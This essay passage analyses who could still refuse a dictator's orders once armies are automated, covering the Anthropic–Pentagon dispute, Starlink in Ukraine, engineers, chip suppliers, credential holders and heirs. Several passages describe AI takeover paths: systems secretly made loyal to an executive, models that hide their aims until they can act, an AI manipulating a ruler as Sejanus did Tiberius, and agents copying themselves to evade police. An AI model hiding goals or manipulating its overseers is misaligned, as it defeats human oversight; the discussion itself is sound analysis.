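Other parts of the dispute would carry over to a dictatorship. Anthropic had little leverage because the Pentagon could get a similar product elsewhere, just as Japarov could replace Tashiyev with one of Tashiyev's own deputies. Mythos was the exception. Officials wanted it within weeks of declaring Anthropic a security risk, presumably because they had nothing as good, so a supplier may have leverage while it is ahead of its rivals. The six-month phase-out also suggests that parts of the government could not stop using Claude overnight. A dictator in the same position would have to keep his supplier cooperative for those months, though he could use harsher threats.

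The government also has a reasonable case against a private veto. Anthropic's two limits would have restrained the state, but the owner of another company might use the same power for his own purposes, and voters could not remove him.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a live service can switch it off, which Anthropic could not do with a model it had delivered. Elon Musk's company SpaceX operates Starlink, a satellite internet network that Ukraine's army came to depend on after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to turn off, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

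In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious incident. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022 Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was attacking. Staff complied, at least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, so if the shutdown happened as described, it delayed the offensive but did not stop it.

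Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to, so it could not treat SpaceX as the Pentagon later treated Anthropic. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made Ukraine's army less dependent on Musk's goodwill, but SpaceX still ran the satellites. A ruler whose police drones relied on a foreign service like this would give its owner a veto over them, so he would have good reason to insist on systems that run on his own computers.

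### Engineers

The engineers who maintain an automated army could stop repairing and updating it. A strike would affect robots and data centers sooner than the AI models, because a deployed model does not degrade by itself. A ruler who ran a model on his own machines could keep using it after the people who trained it walked out. Engineers with direct access to a system might be able to stop it at once, but if Reuters's account of Kherson is right, Starlink's staff used their access to carry out the owner's order.

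Engineers are fairly well placed to coordinate because they work in small teams, know people at rival companies, and can judge how much damage a walkout would do. The thirty technicians who left the Philippine vote count in 1986 had similar advantages. But a dictator would know this too, and could watch a few hundred specialists much more easily than an army.

Replacing them would be hard at first, since he would need people with the same skills whom he had reason to trust. AI may eventually solve this problem. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but management decides this would harm productivity. Once the system replaces them, the company has fewer people who could refuse an order or warn outsiders about it.

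### Suppliers of models and chips

A supplier that runs its AI model on its own computers can cut off a customer immediately. Withholding chips takes longer to have an effect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and the main ones depend on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A handful of governments could therefore agree on an embargo, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 when they restricted exports of chipmaking equipment that China wanted. But chips already delivered keep working for years, so an embargo would do little to stop a police force that had bought enough of them.

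Competition makes it hard for companies to refuse together, as OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon showed. A ruler can encourage that competition by buying from several companies. If their products are interchangeable, any one company's refusal is then less effective. But if each company controlled a different, essential part of the army, any one of them could still stop it.

Most autocrats would depend on a foreign supplier, whose government would have a say in whether the service continued. That government could abandon the ruler when its own interests changed, as Assad's patrons did. While it supported him, it would probably ask for bases, minerals or votes at the United Nations. It would have little reason to ask for elections that might bring a less friendly government to power.

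### Officials with access

Someone has to hold the credentials for commanding the machines, and rulers will usually share them because they travel, sleep and fall ill. If five officials hold credentials, the ruler can decide how many of them must approve an order before the machines carry it out.

| Approvals required | Holders needed to block an order | Holders needed to seize control |
|---|---|---|
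| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If all five must approve, any one of them can refuse on behalf of the whole army. If one approval is enough, nobody can block an order alone, but a single disloyal official can give the machines new orders. The numbers in the last two columns always add up to six, so the ruler can make the system harder to block only by making it easier to seize. This is a form of the guardianship dilemma in which passwords take the place of soldiers. The ruler could keep the only credential himself, but he would have to trust the technicians who issued it, and anyone who took it from him would control the whole army.

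Officials of this kind could coordinate easily if they knew who the others were. Each would be weak alone, because the ruler could cancel a suspect's access in minutes. Bashir could not have dismissed Hemedti so easily, because Hemedti's soldiers would still have been there afterward.

### Heirs and rivals

A crown prince or an ambitious general would rarely want to stop the machines, because he would hope to use them. The same is true of an executive who had secretly kept control of systems his company sold. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and how each generation could pass on that loyalty until loyal systems reached the military. Researchers have built experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Armies have not knowingly deployed any such models, and it is uncertain whether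 testers would detect one.

Seizing the controls takes only a few people, unlike a strike, so coordination is easier. A ruler can dismiss rivals he knows about, but he eventually needs a successor, who stands to gain from his death.

Automation could make an orderly succession easier. The mamluks who had served al-Salih killed his son because their loyalty was to al-Salih himself. Machines that obeyed whoever held an office would obey the son as readily as the father, but they would also obey a usurper who held it.

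### Harari's Tiberius

AI systems could also refuse orders or take control. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators are probably the weakest point in humanity's defenses against AI, because the easiest way for an AI to gain power would be to win the trust of "some paranoid Tiberius." The emperor Tiberius left Rome for good in AD 26 and settled on Capri. He relied on Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, who controlled much of the information that reached him. Sejanus used that control to destroy his own rivals. In Harari's account, Tiberius became little more than a puppet.

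In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their subordinates, which agrees with Svolik's figures. He argued that an AI would need to manipulate only one person to control an autocracy. In the United States, an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

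The end of the story fits his argument less well. In AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the same day. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him in a letter carried by a trusted slave. Tiberius escaped because Sejanus did not control all the messages that reached him and another officer could take over Sejanus's command. A ruler who had replaced his officers and informants with copies of one AI model might have neither advantage. He could buy a second model to check the first, but he would need some way to tell which one was right.

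The example also depends on the adviser having ambitions. Sejanus certainly had them, but we cannot infer from Roman history whether an AI adviser would.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It adds that hackers and hostile AI agents can attack from abroad, and that AI agents can copy or relocate themselves faster than the police can respond. It also predicts that competition over AI will tie dictators more closely to the booms and crashes of the world economy. The danger of hacking is the most convincing argument, because an intruder could capture more if the army were automated. But democracies face the same risks, and a foreign government that hacked a dictator's police robots would make him less secure without making his subjects freer.

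### Whether machines would refuse

A dictator should worry about an AI system that did not reliably stay within the limits its developers had set, because it might ignore an order to shoot. His opponents could not count on such a system either, since it might also shoot without an order.

Whether a model deliberately refused would depend on its training. Claude is trained to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, and a ruler who bought it or a similar model might find that it rejected his orders in a crisis. He would have strong reason to test for this first and choose a more obedient model. If he trained his own, he could choose not to train it to refuse.

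The ten commanders in the Philippine example had different thresholds for defecting, but ten identical copies of one model in the same situation would share one. All ten would refuse at once if that threshold were zero, and none would if it were one or higher, because each would refuse only after another had. In Manila, the crowd and General Ramos won over the army unit by unit, which protesters could not do with an army of such copies. Real copies would be in different places and receive different orders, so their behavior would vary somewhat, but probably much less than that of ten people.

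### Fewer people to win over

Automation would therefore probably shift the power to refuse to other people before eliminating it. As long as the machines need outside suppliers, human maintenance and more than one person with access, somebody other than the ruler will be able to stop them. It is less clear whether these people would use that power.

A plot is safer with fewer people. Suppose each participant has a 5 percent chance of informing on the others. A plot that needs 40 people stays secret about 13 percent of the time, while one that needs four stays secret about 81 percent of the time. But a ruler can also keep four people content more easily than an officer corps, if he knows who they are. With a million dollars a year to spend on loyalty, he can give 40 people $25,000 each or four people $250,000 each, and he can afford to have all four followed.

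Money is less reliable in a crisis. Hemedti was rich when he abandoned Bashir, and he expected to stay rich afterwards. An engineer or credential holder whom the next ruler will also need can expect the same, so high pay may prevent years of grumbling but not a sudden betrayal.

The larger loss comes from the change in who can refuse. The junior officers who protected the crowd in Khartoum and the Romanian soldiers who stopped shooting belonged to large forces drawn from the population they faced. A foreign chip supplier or a well-paid official with a password has much less in common with protesters. Some engineers might refuse on the protesters' behalf, as some of Anthropic's supporters did in court, but a dictator would choose his engineers partly to avoid this.

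Among the holders, heirs and rivals would have the strongest motive to act, and they would want to keep the system running. After seizing it, they would need fewer allies than an ordinary coup leader and would have less reason to share power or call an election. Svolik would count the result as another removal by insiders, while Geddes and colleagues might well record no change of regime.
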